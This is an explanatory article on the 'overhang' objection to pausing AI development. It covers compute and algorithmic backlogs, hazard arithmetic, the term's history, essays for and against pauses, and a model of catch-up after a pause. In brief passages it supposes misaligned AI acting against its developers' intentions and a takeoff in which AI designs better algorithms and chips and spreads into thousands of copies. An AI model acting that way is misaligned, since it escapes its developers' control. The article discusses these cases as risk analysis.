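# Compute and algorithmic overhang as an objection to slowing AI development

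## What the overhang objection claims

The overhang objection is an argument against slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). People who raise it usually grant that advanced AI could be dangerous. They worry that a restriction on training the strongest models doesn't restrict much of what goes into those models. Factories keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so when the restriction ends, developers can use the whole backlog, called the "overhang," at once. If that sudden advance is more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced, the slowdown has done harm.

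The objection applies to proposals that are now quite specific. The first option in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a plan from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a mandatory temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies keep for internal use. Whether such a pause would reduce the danger or only delay and concentrate it depends on what happens to chips and methods in the meantime.

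### Compute, training and methods

Compute is the computing capacity that AI developers use: specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. A lab, meaning a company or institute that builds AI models, divides its compute among running finished models for customers (inference), capability research and some safety research. Capability research means training stronger models and running the experiments that lead to better ones. All these jobs use the same chips, so a rule that takes compute away from one frees it for the others.

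A training run is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a very large body of data. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. A frontier training run produces a model at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. The compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to an estimate from earlier measurements cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economics paper on rules for pacing AI.

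Algorithms improve as well, letting labs reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A lab that gets four times as many chips and a method that needs a third of the computation has twelve times the effective compute it had before. In an example from outside AI, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, cites a report by advisers to the US president that attributes a factor of roughly 1,000 to better hardware and roughly 43,000 to better algorithms.

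The objection is worrying because gains in chips and methods multiply. If both improve tenfold during a pause, a lab that could use them in full as soon as the pause ended would have a hundred times the effective compute it had when the pause began.

### Why the timing of risk matters

To compare a pause with steady progress, one has to add up risk over months or years. The standard tool is the hazard: the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is

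P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because a catastrophe in March removes the chance of a first catastrophe in April. The gap widens as hazards grow: a cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent.

Lowering P requires lowering the total hazard H, so making one year safer doesn't help if the next becomes more dangerous by the same amount. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that under steady progress the hazard is 0.01 in each of 24 months, so H = 0.24 and P is about 21 percent. Under a pause, the hazard drops to 0.002 a month for the first year, but labs then make up all the lost ground in the second year, at a hazard of 0.03 a month. H is then 0.024 + 0.36 = 0.384, and P is about 32 percent.

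The result reverses if the catch-up year is less dangerous. If researchers used the quiet year to learn how to make models safer, and the hazard in the catch-up year were 0.015 a month, the total would be 0.204 and P about 18 percent, which is lower than under steady progress. The break-even point in this example is a catch-up hazard of 0.018 a month. Much of the dispute over the objection is about whether the real hazard would be above or below such a break-even point, and nobody has measured the hazards.

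### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. A law, an agreement or a voluntary decision holds frontier training back for some period.
2. During that period chips and methods keep improving.
3. The limit ends.
4. Labs then catch up quickly, using what has accumulated.
5. Quick progress is more dangerous than the steady progress that would have happened without the limit.

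Each premise can fail while the others hold.

Not every slowdown holds training back in the way the argument needs. A 2023 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, gives two counterexamples: measures that make compute more expensive, and measures that slow the spread of ideas. Both reduce the inputs themselves, so there is no backlog for anyone to release. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the likely course of AI development.)

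Progress in chips and algorithms might also stall during a pause, even if no rule targets it. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, and the only market for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A ban on progress in AI would therefore probably cut demand and slow the improvement of chips, as Jeffrey Heninger argues in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023). Algorithmic progress may depend on chips too, since researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model based on that assumption, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI systems can complete. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable. If it holds, a rule that forbids only the largest runs could make algorithms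 improve faster than before by freeing chips for small experiments.

The limit might not end, or might not end all at once. Heninger points out that governments often extend temporary bans, and tend to keep some restrictions when they do lift a ban. Stein-Perlman says a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly reverses or evades it. He lists ways that could happen, including expiry without renewal, a court ruling, and alarm at a rival's progress. Raising the limit a little each year would release the backlog gradually.

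The objection's least certain premise is that labs would catch up after a pause. Stein-Perlman describes two simplified pictures. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a lab that stops and restarts jumps back up to it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause leaves the lab a year behind permanently. He thinks the truth lies between them but does not know where. Labs may not return fully to the curve because they learn by doing. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a lab that had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. AI progress also speeds up further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, new recruits and AI tools for research, and a paused lab forgoes some of each.

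Finally, fast progress after a pause might not be worse than steady progress. The argument that it would be worse is that safety researchers would have fewer months with each new generation of models, and society would have less time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrived. Stein-Perlman adds that time is most useful near the end, when the models researchers can study most resemble the dangerous ones. But a pause also gives researchers time, and if they can do useful safety work on existing models, a paused year followed by a fast year may be better than two ordinary years, as in the example with a catch-up hazard of 0.015.

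The objection needs all five premises to hold. The first can be granted, since a pause is what is under discussion. If each of the other four has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is about 41 percent. That is high enough to matter if the result is a worse catastrophe, but much lower than the likelihood of each premise might suggest. The premises can also be partly true. If labs recover half the lost ground, the pause has still caused some delay, and the question becomes whether that delay justified a more turbulent year afterwards. Someone can therefore believe in partial overhang and still favour pausing.

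### How the word changed its meaning

The term "overhang" predates the debate about pausing AI development and originally had a different meaning. In a 2012 book chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the idea to describe computing hardware already in place when someone first writes software with human-level intelligence. LessWrong contributors were drafting a wiki entry on computing overhang in October 2012, according to its revision history. In that entry, which emphasizes algorithms, an overhang exists when new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently than earlier ones did. Human-level systems might then need only a small fraction of the easily available hardware, and anyone could copy them onto a great many computers.

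Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term widely known. Bostrom, a philosopher, asked how fast AI might move from roughly human level to far beyond it, a transition he called the takeoff. He gave unused hardware as one reason it could be quick. Another was a "content overhang", the mass of text on the internet that a fast-reading machine could absorb quickly.

*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading-group discussion of the relevant chapter, includes an early challenge to the overhang argument. One participant asked why a project close to human-level AI would not already be using plenty of hardware, if hardware was cheap and helpful. The participant also argued that a weaker system would already have read the internet. Another replied that the ability to use such resources might arrive in a single jump, but conceded that the overhang could not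 explain the jump itself. The sceptic has turned out to be right about text, at least, since developers trained language models on a large part of the internet long before anyone claimed that the models matched humans across the board.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, gives what became the standard definition of the older sense. It uses the term for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. As soon as there is one such system, there are probably a great many. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI starts out rare.

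If the danger is that software arrives late, when many chips are idle, then perhaps developers should hurry, so that the best systems always use a large share of the world's computing power and no single breakthrough can suddenly add thousands of copies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adopted this argument in 2023. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book warning against building superintelligence, describes the argument and rejects it. The page also notes that if building an AI takes much more compute than running it, the end of training frees enough hardware to run many fast copies, however hard developers have raced. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimates that if an approach like today's language models reaches human-level performance, the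 hardware that trained the model could run millions of copies of it at once.

In the debate on pausing AI, "overhang" came to mean the gap that a pause opens. Stein-Perlman defines it as how much the top labs could improve their models' capabilities in a short time if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly through larger training runs. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude. If the largest run so far took 10^27 FLOP and a lab could do a 10^28 FLOP run next month, the overhang is one order of magnitude. Heninger imagines a worldwide five-year ban on capabilities progress and defines the overhang as the difference between what AI can do at a given time under the ban and what it could do if the ban had never existed or were completely lifted.

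Overhang originally meant a jump in the number of copies of an AI system when new software arrives, but the objection uses it to mean a jump in the capability of the best model when a restriction ends. Evidence for one kind of jump therefore does little to support the other. devrandom's estimate may well be right, but it doesn't show whether a lab could make up three lost years in six months.

People also often use "hardware overhang" to mean that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. That claim is empty until one specifies the algorithms, because good enough algorithms would need very little hardware. A more careful version is that one or two insights might be enough to make human-level AI possible with far less compute than today's largest training runs use. By 2026 the word "overhang" had spread to economic commentary. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute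 Crunch* (2026) uses it for the chip factories, digital text and computerised office work that were already in place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and that fed the boom afterwards.

One proposal separates overhangs by whether they come before or after human-level AI. An overhang before that point exists if somebody could find an algorithm good enough for human-level AI while training runs are still much smaller than money and chips would allow. An overhang after that point is how much more intelligence a better design would get from the same training compute as the first human-level system. Bostrom's concern with the takeoff is mostly about the later period. A pause now would affect the earlier one, although both kinds of overhang could remain after a pause at the threshold of human-level AI.

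A simpler definition is that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This is close to Stein-Perlman's definition, and it is the one that fits the argument about slowing down. Here, compute overhang means existing computing capacity that nobody is using for frontier training, which would let developers scale up quickly. Algorithmic overhang means known but unused improvements in method that would raise capability as soon as training resumed. A pause stops frontier capability research for a period, while a slowdown only reduces its pace. Catch-up growth is progress after a pause that is faster than the earlier trend, as labs use the accumulated inputs.

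By this definition, some compute overhang always exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, and much of that went to serving customers. The objection concerns only the additional overhang that a pause would create.

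### What a slowdown holds back

"Slowing down AI" can mean several different policies, and each leaves a different stock behind.

The mildest kind of slowdown stops companies from releasing models but lets them keep training new ones. No compute overhang builds up, because companies keep using their chips to train frontier models. Unreleased models accumulate instead, and their eventual release causes a sudden jump in the capabilities available to the public, though not to the labs.

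The objection best fits a cap on the size of training runs. Chipmakers and most researchers would continue their work, so both compute and algorithmic overhang can grow. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Cruxes for overhang* feared that a cap would itself increase algorithmic overhang. The commenter reasoned that researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for ways to use it, while researchers with a fixed budget would look for much more efficient methods, some of which might work even better at large scale once the cap was lifted. Stein-Perlman doubted this because labs already have every reason to look for such methods. Neither had data from an actual cap.

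A broader pause would stop all capability research. One way to enforce it, in the AI Futures Project's plan, is to make companies spend all their compute on inference. If the rule works, companies would find few new methods, and mainly chips would accumulate. But a company would have to take those chips away from paying customers to use them for training. Gan compares this with a pause that moves research chips to safety work, which would leave the same hardware but more knowledge of how to use it safely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes something narrower. If AI systems come to automate AI research in ways that cross a set danger threshold, incentives would shift compute and staff from those activities into, for instance, inference and new applications. Ordinary research and algorithmic progress would continue.

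Limits on chip production, by contrast, would leave little unused, because labs could still train whatever their existing chips allowed and would use each better method as they found it. Some backlog is still possible, for instance in chip designs that manufacturers had ready but could not build, but the main effect is delay. In the illustrative scenario in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compute grows more slowly, so AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and no stock of idle chips builds up.

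## The case for and against, as argued in essays

OpenAI makes its version of the overhang argument in one sentence of a footnote. Critics of the company have quoted that sentence ever since, but it doesn't mention a pause.

### What Altman meant

Sam Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, February 2023) says that society neither can nor should permanently stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A footnote says that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination of timing and takeoff speed was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. They expected an early AGI to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", and a slow takeoff to leave more time to learn how to make AI safe.

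The word "overhang" confused readers. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that if AGI came very soon, labs would still have a lot of room to spend more on compute, so the overhang would be large. Another replied that Altman probably meant that hardware improves over time, so after a ten-year delay chips might be good enough to run AGI on a small cluster of machines or even a laptop.

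That reply fits Altman's sentence better. He was comparing a world that reaches AGI with few chips to one that reaches it with many, which is the older sense of "overhang." The puzzled commenter was thinking of how much labs could still scale up their training runs. An early AGI could easily arrive when the world has few chips and labs have plenty of room for larger training runs, so the two readers weren't really disagreeing about the facts.

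Altman's sentence therefore supports the objection to pausing only if a pause would delay AGI without slowing chipmakers much. He also wrote in the same essay that it may at some point be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, and that developers will probably need to slow down together at critical moments. Later writers blamed such limits on training compute for creating overhangs.

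Altman's argument makes the empirical claim that racing leaves fewer spare chips when AGI arrives. But a lab that races also buys chips, which pays for more chip production. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, contrasts Altman's chip plans with his 2023 argument. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same complaint on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling the argument an excuse for rushing.

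This is better evidence about Altman's motives than about overhangs, since an argument can be sound even if its author ignores it. But it does show a weakness in the argument, because if racing enlarges the stock of chips, spare hardware might not be scarce when an early AGI arrives. Neither side offered a measurement of how much racing enlarges the stock, though one could be made.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the argument would fail even if labs kept every chip busy. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, so a gradual increase can suddenly have very large effects. Human intelligence, for example, developed gradually from something like a chimpanzee's, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that took a large share of the world's compute to run might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of faster systems might soon follow. They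 see a lot of room for such improvement, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison shows that far more efficient thinking is physically possible, but not how quickly an AI would discover how to do it.

### The argument turned against a pause

Hadshar and Lintz connect Altman's argument to the case against pausing in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They think the compute overhang is plausibly low now compared with later. They list things that could raise it abruptly, including new computing technology, a surge of capital, and regulation, and say that a moratorium on large training runs would add to it directly. They acknowledge that this alone doesn't make speed the safer choice. Time during the takeoff must also be worth more than time before it, since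 otherwise the extra years before a late takeoff could be worth more than the slower pace of an early one.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett warns that when a pause ends, capabilities could jump almost overnight as labs put all their compute to use, and that a longer pause would probably make the jump bigger. A longer pause plausibly builds a larger backlog. But "almost overnight" is a much stronger claim, because labs would still have to assemble the hardware, get a much larger training run working and wait for it to finish.

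Karnofsky makes a more careful version of the argument in *We're Not Ready*. He thinks that training models even slightly bigger than the strongest existing ones adds appreciably to the danger, but he fears that a campaign for a pause would win only a partial one, which stopped large training runs and left algorithms, hardware and improvements to finished models alone. A partial pause could collapse if labs found a way to scale up that the law didn't cover, or if the public decided that the pause's advocates had cried wolf. Progress might then be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense. Karnofsky is worried about a badly designed pause, and he leaves open whether a broader one would have the same result.

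The fullest case against pausing is *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* by the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023). She argues that nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, comes from sudden jumps in capability, because gradual progress lets people see what goes wrong with one generation of models and correct it in the next. She thinks even a moderately sudden transition is significantly riskier than a smooth one. This makes her argument harder to dismiss, since it holds even if labs only partly catch up after a pause to where they would have been without one.

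Belrose's main reason for opposing a pause is the risk of tyranny, and she ranks the danger of a faster takeoff from overhang second. In a note at the top of the essay, she says she doubts anyone could establish an effective global pause, and that she would oppose one anyway because the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. In discussion with critics, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if the enforcement worked, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent. Someone who thinks a technical failure is much more likely would have to weigh these risks again, because both the harm from a sudden jump and the benefit of extra time for safety work would be greater.

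Her critics said that few people held the position she was attacking. Supporters of a moratorium generally want it to lead to lasting regulation. The critics agreed that dropping every limit at once would be dangerous but said nobody was proposing it. Their reply describes the proposals fairly, but a law can end in ways its supporters didn't propose, as Karnofsky's examples show.

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularised the term, returned to the subject twelve years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that hardware and algorithms keep improving until the pause ends, and the backlog then produces explosive progress, riskier than a steady advance. He adds that the world would have lost the chance to learn from living with weaker AI systems. (His extreme case is a pause that lasts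 until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware.)

Supporters of a pause have answered that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when people agreed that it was safe to go on. That is true almost by definition, but it leaves open whether governments could write and enforce such rules. Supporters have a better reply about adaptation. Existing AI systems would stay in use during a pause, so people would keep learning to live with them, and would probably learn more than they do when a new model arrives every few months. But they would miss experience with intermediate levels of capability, and how much that matters depends on how quickly AI passed through those levels after the pause.

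Bostrom's paper also relies little on overhang, which his mathematical models leave out. The models favour short delays largely because he counts only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die each day, many from conditions that an advanced AI might cure. He expects safety work to go fastest once a system capable of AGI exists, so he would move quickly to that point and then perhaps pause briefly before deployment. He says the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

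### A side effect against the main effect

People who raise the overhang objection often move between two conclusions. The weaker is that a pause would help less than its supporters hope, because labs would later make up some of the lost progress. The stronger is that a pause would leave the world in more danger than no pause, and only this conclusion makes pausing a mistake on safety grounds.

The strong conclusion holds only if the rebound does more harm than the delay does good. According to a prominent reply on LessWrong, written in 2023 and published the following year, this puts the burden of proof on the objector, because delay is the direct effect of a pause and the rebound is a side effect. Side effects sometimes outweigh a policy's direct effect, but one shouldn't assume so before looking at the particular case. This seems right as a starting point, though a detailed account of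 a badly drafted cap could overturn it.

The direct effect of a pause is clearest if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. In that case, a three-year pause gives the world time it would not have had. Someone who thinks such AI is twenty years away would expect much less benefit from the same pause.

The reply also argues that a pause would cut labs' demand for data centres, research and recruits as well as chips, and that several of these have to be built up in sequence. Chip factories take years to build, and the people who would use the chips take years to develop their skills. If a pause held back only one input while the others kept growing, a sharp spike afterwards would be quite likely. If it slowed all of them, labs would need time to work through much of the same sequence later.

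A calculation from the other side of that debate shows how large the backlog could look. If three generations of chips appear during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, hardware improves 64-fold. If algorithms improve as much, the combined gain is 4,096-fold. If the amount labs will spend on a run also doubles every year, the total is about 32,000-fold.

These numbers are too high. The calculation uses Nvidia's gaming cards, whose generations have come roughly two years apart, so three years would bring about an eightfold improvement at the assumed rate. If algorithms and spending each grow by the same factor, the total increase is 512-fold. Investors would also be unlikely to double their budgets every year for something the law forbids. Chips and spending together contribute a factor of 64, which is exactly how much training compute would have grown in three years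 without a pause, at its usual rate of doubling every six months. The labs would have used this compute anyway, so a pause can be dangerous only if it leads them to use it much faster.

Critics of the overhang objection argued that the 2023 shortage of AI chips showed labs had no large reserve of hardware. Defenders replied that chipmakers also sell to gamers and to companies running existing models, so production would continue during a pause and the shortage would be over by the time the pause ended. The shortage can't settle this, because it shows only that supply limited progress at the time. Frontier training's share of chip demand is better evidence. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it is under half, so a narrow cap on training would probably leave most demand intact. The defenders therefore seem to be right on this point, at least about narrow caps.

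The objection depends mostly on how quickly labs would use up the overhang after a pause. Safety researchers lose time with advancing models only if labs catch up faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that steady progress would reach dangerous AI in 24 months, and that labs instead pause for 36 months and then get there in 9. Researchers lose 15 months with steadily improving models and gain 36 months with unchanging ones. The pause harms their work overall only if a month with improving models is worth more than 2.4 months with unchanging ones. If catching up takes 24 months or longer, they lose no time with improving models. For people who already expect the final approach to dangerous AI to take only a couple of years, the objection therefore works only if labs would catch up within months.

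### Returning to the old curve or resuming from where one stopped

In a post for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two ways progress could go after a pause, which let us say more precisely when a rebound would be dangerous.

Suppose capability rises by one unit a month and AI becomes dangerous at level 36. The table shows what a one-year pause does in each picture, depending on when it begins.

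| Pause | Labs return to the old curve | Labs resume at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Months 12 to 24 | Danger arrives in month 36, as it would have anyway. Levels 12 to 24 pass in a rush. | Danger arrives in month 48, with no rush. |
| Months 30 to 42 | Danger arrives in month 42. Levels 30 to 42 pass in a rush. | Danger arrives in month 48, with no rush. |

An early pause followed by a complete rebound achieves no delay, but the rush ends well before the models become dangerous, and the last year is the same as it would have been without a pause. The objection describes the late pause, after which labs rush straight through the dangerous level. Yet the late pause gains time even with a complete rebound, six months in this example. If labs recover half the lost ground after the early pause, the models become dangerous in month 42 and the rush covers only six levels.

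The example assumes that labs stop moving unusually fast once they reach the old curve, and that rapid progress at low capability levels doesn't affect what comes later. Belrose would probably dispute the second assumption, since labs that skip over weaker systems learn less from them. Even so, the size of a rebound isn't enough to tell how harmful it is.

Stein-Perlman proposes thought experiments to find out which picture is closer to the truth. One is to estimate how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a model trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, progress depends mostly on compute, and a lab with a large new stock of chips could jump ahead. If it would have been much worse, labs need knowledge that accumulates over the intervening years, and the rebound depends on how much of it they can gain while paused. Another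 is to ask what would stop a lab from doing a 10^28 FLOP training run right away, and whether most of the compute would be wasted. These questions have empirical answers, although Stein-Perlman doubts that history offers a good analogue, meaning a technology whose main input grew steadily until something external imposed a pause.

The two pictures also differ on how much a lab loses by pausing alone. If labs return to the old curve, the leader regains its lead soon after it restarts, but if they resume at the old rate, it loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses. An opponent of pausing therefore can't fully claim both that the rebound would be nearly complete and that the leader would permanently lose its place, though rivals could still do something irreversible while the leader waited. Bostrom likes the option of a leading developer using up its lead on safety precautions, partly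 because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months.

### Whether spending has reached its limit

Altman's argument depends on faster progress now making later progress slower. Lukas Gloor, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (2023) that it would do so only under one condition. Gloor divides the growth of training runs into two phases. During the "ramp-up", runs grow because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more compute. Once a run costs as much as the richest developer is willing to pay, further growth comes mainly from cheaper chips and is much slower.

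For example, suppose that the largest run costs $1 billion and that nobody would ever pay more than $100 billion for one. Spending can then grow at most a hundredfold. After that, runs grow only as fast as the compute a dollar buys, which is about 1.4-fold a year if it doubles every two years. Racing to the limit therefore makes this slower growth start sooner.

If dangerous AI needs a run larger than $100 billion can buy today, racing now could help, because the world would approach the danger at the slower pace that follows the ramp-up. If a $20 billion run is enough, dangerous AI arrives during the ramp-up. Racing then mostly brings it sooner, while plenty of unused money remains to scale it up further. Someone who opposes limits on training compute for Altman's reason must either be confident that dangerous AI will arrive only after the ramp-up, or accept a probable disaster if it arrives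 earlier in exchange for a better outcome if it arrives later.

Gloor thinks this confidence is unjustified. He also finds the gamble unattractive, because slowing down too late can't be corrected, while slowing down too early may do little harm. If dangerous AI is more than a decade away, it matters less that some developers evade the limits, because they can't yet build anything catastrophic. But he doesn't consider the harms of acting early carefully enough. An early limit that expires could discredit later ones, which is the first item on Bostrom's list of ways a pause might go wrong.

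Nobody knows the most that any developer will pay for a training run, or how large a run would produce dangerous AI. The deals that Lovely mentions show that spending was still rising steeply in 2025. As long as it is still rising, anyone who says that limits on training now would make the takeoff faster has to argue that the dangerous run is far off.

The condition applies to Altman's claim more than to the rebound after a pause. After a pause during the ramp-up, developers would still have the same room to increase spending, and they would also have better chips and methods. Gloor concludes that if dangerous AI arrives during the ramp-up, racing now would change the speed of the takeoff slightly at most, but he doesn't estimate how much a pause would add.

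### Time or stronger models

Most of these disagreements lead back to whether safety researchers need stronger models or mainly need time.

Belrose thinks alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, need stronger models, and she cites the field's history as evidence. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she says, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they did theory and small experiments, which she thinks produced little and entrenched mistaken ideas. Since then, researchers have developed practical ways to make language models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. She expects a pause to bring another "winter" in which researchers speculate without experiments to correct them. Altman made a similar claim in 2023 when he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, though he didn't say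 which work he meant.

The historical comparison is flawed because a pause today would leave researchers with today's models, which are far better objects of study than anything they had before 2020. Returns would probably diminish as researchers ran out of new things to learn from the same models, but more slowly than if they had started with nothing. Critics such as Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute what the recent progress amounts to, since they think training a model to behave well isn't the same as giving it goals that would stay safe if it became much more capable. If they are right, the success of the new methods is weak evidence about whether stronger models help with the hard part of the problem.

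Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment requires serial effort, in which each step depends on the one before, so more people or computers can't shorten it much. A rapid succession of new models doesn't shorten it either. They doubt that confronting people with ever smarter AI as fast as possible is a good way to build the engineering discipline the task needs. In comments on a draft of the 2023 essay, Soares told Altman that if capabilities stopped advancing, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on, such as making the inner workings of models understandable. He didn't show that this work would be enough to make later models safe.

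Bostrom argues that the value of time depends on when it comes. He supposes that once a system capable of AGI exists, researchers would make very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, because they could test the real system and use it to help with the research. Progress might then slow but remain fast for another year or so, followed by steadily diminishing returns. This pattern is plausible, but he assumes it rather than deriving it from data. It also depends on the developers recognising the moment and being willing to stop.

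Gloor doubts that anyone can wait until AI is almost dangerous before slowing down. Even a perfect limit on training compute wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, so the world couldn't stay just short of dangerous AI for long. He would therefore slow down earlier, even if some of the time is less useful. He also suspects that AI will speed up the easy parts of research long before it can help with the hard parts of alignment. But he concedes that GPT-3 probably made a big difference to the field, and guesses that most alignment researchers expect stronger models to make their work more valuable. He suggests asking them how much they benefit from access to the most powerful models and large amounts of compute. Their answers would be some evidence, though they would be opinions rather than results.

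The essays may overstate the choice between giving safety researchers more time and giving them stronger models. Stein-Perlman points out that a lab can let outside safety researchers study a strong model without releasing it. Gloor imagines rules that would let an expert commission approve a large training run it judged safe and important. Such rules could give safety researchers both more time and some stronger models, although labs would also learn something from each approved run about building the next one.

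## What mathematical models of risk say about a pause

Whether a rebound after a pause would be dangerous depends on how danger varies with the speed of progress. The essays mostly leave that relationship unstated, but a mathematical model has to specify it. In the most detailed calculation, from Gan's working paper on rules for pacing AI, a pause early in the final stretch of development lowers the risk of catastrophe even though the lab rushes afterwards and nobody learns anything about safety while it waits. But the result depends on an assumption about speed that supporters of the overhang objection would reject, and a different assumption can reverse it.

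### Compute, capability and hazard

Gan follows one lab from the point where AI can fully automate software engineering to the point where AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A capability index, F, rises from 0 at the first point to 1 at the second, which takes 18 months at full speed.

The lab's compute, K, grows exponentially whatever the lab does with it:

K(t) = K₀ · e^(Gt)

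In the paper's example, compute doubles every six months. The lab divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. If x is the share that goes to capability research (half, at full speed), then the speed of progress v, meaning the capability gained per month, is

v = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

The exponent ε measures how much research speeds up with more compute. Gan sets it to 1/2, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) accounts for AI models helping to build their successors. In the example, it makes research ten times as fast at the end of the climb as at the start for the same compute. The remaining factor, (xK)^ε, is the lab's research capacity, which doubles in a year because compute quadruples.

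The hazard, λ, has two parts:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · v] · e^(−S)

State hazard, h, comes from having a model of capability F in the world. It adds up over time because a deployed model gets new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It is k for each unit of capability gained, so the step hazard per month is k times the speed of capability growth. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and each additional 0.69 of S halves them.

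To see what speed does on its own, leave out safety knowledge and divide by v, which turns hazard per month into hazard per unit of capability:

h/v + k

A lab that moves half as fast spends twice as long at each level, so it faces twice the state hazard. Its step hazard doesn't change, because it still takes the same steps. In this model, a lasting slowdown raises the total risk unless researchers use the extra time to make models safer.

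### Catching up

A pause differs from a lasting slowdown because compute keeps growing while the lab waits. Dividing the speed equation by φ(F) and integrating over time shows that reaching a given capability takes a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity, however the lab spreads it over the months.

With capacity doubling every year, the amount a lab accumulates between month a and month b is proportional to 2^(b/12) − 2^(a/12). An uninterrupted climb from month 0 to month 18 therefore takes 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83 units. A lab that pauses for the first 12 months has to accumulate the same 1.83 units between month 12 and its finishing month, T:

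2^(T/12) − 2 = 1.83

This gives 2^(T/12) = 3.83, so T ≈ 23.2. The lab completes the climb in about 11.2 months instead of 18 and finishes only about 5.2 months late.

The same reasoning applies to every intermediate level. If the lab would have reached a level in month t₀ without the pause, it reaches that level with the pause in month t₁, where 2^(t₁/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 1.

| Capability | Month reached without a pause | Month reached with a 12-month pause at the start | Speed at that level, relative to no pause |
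|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 12 | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 21.1 | 1.4 times |
| 1 (end) | 18 | 23.2 | 1.35 times |

The lab restarts at twice its old pace because it has twice the research capacity. Its advantage then shrinks, because a year of extra growth matters less the further it gets. This falls between Stein-Perlman's two scenarios, in which labs either jump back to the old curve or resume at the old rate. Over a much longer stretch of progress, the lab would almost rejoin the old curve, but over 18 months' worth it recovers a little more than half the lost time.

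The delay depends heavily on how fast research capacity grows. If capacity doubled every two years, the lab would restart only 1.4 times as fast and finish about 7.6 months late. If compute didn't grow during the pause, the lab would finish the full 12 months late. The delay doesn't depend on φ, so it would be the same if AI models sped up research a hundredfold instead of tenfold, provided the full-speed climb still took 18 months.

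### How the pause changes the risk

For this comparison, Gan assumes that safety research produces no knowledge. This removes the main reason for a pause and leaves only the pause's effect on timing.

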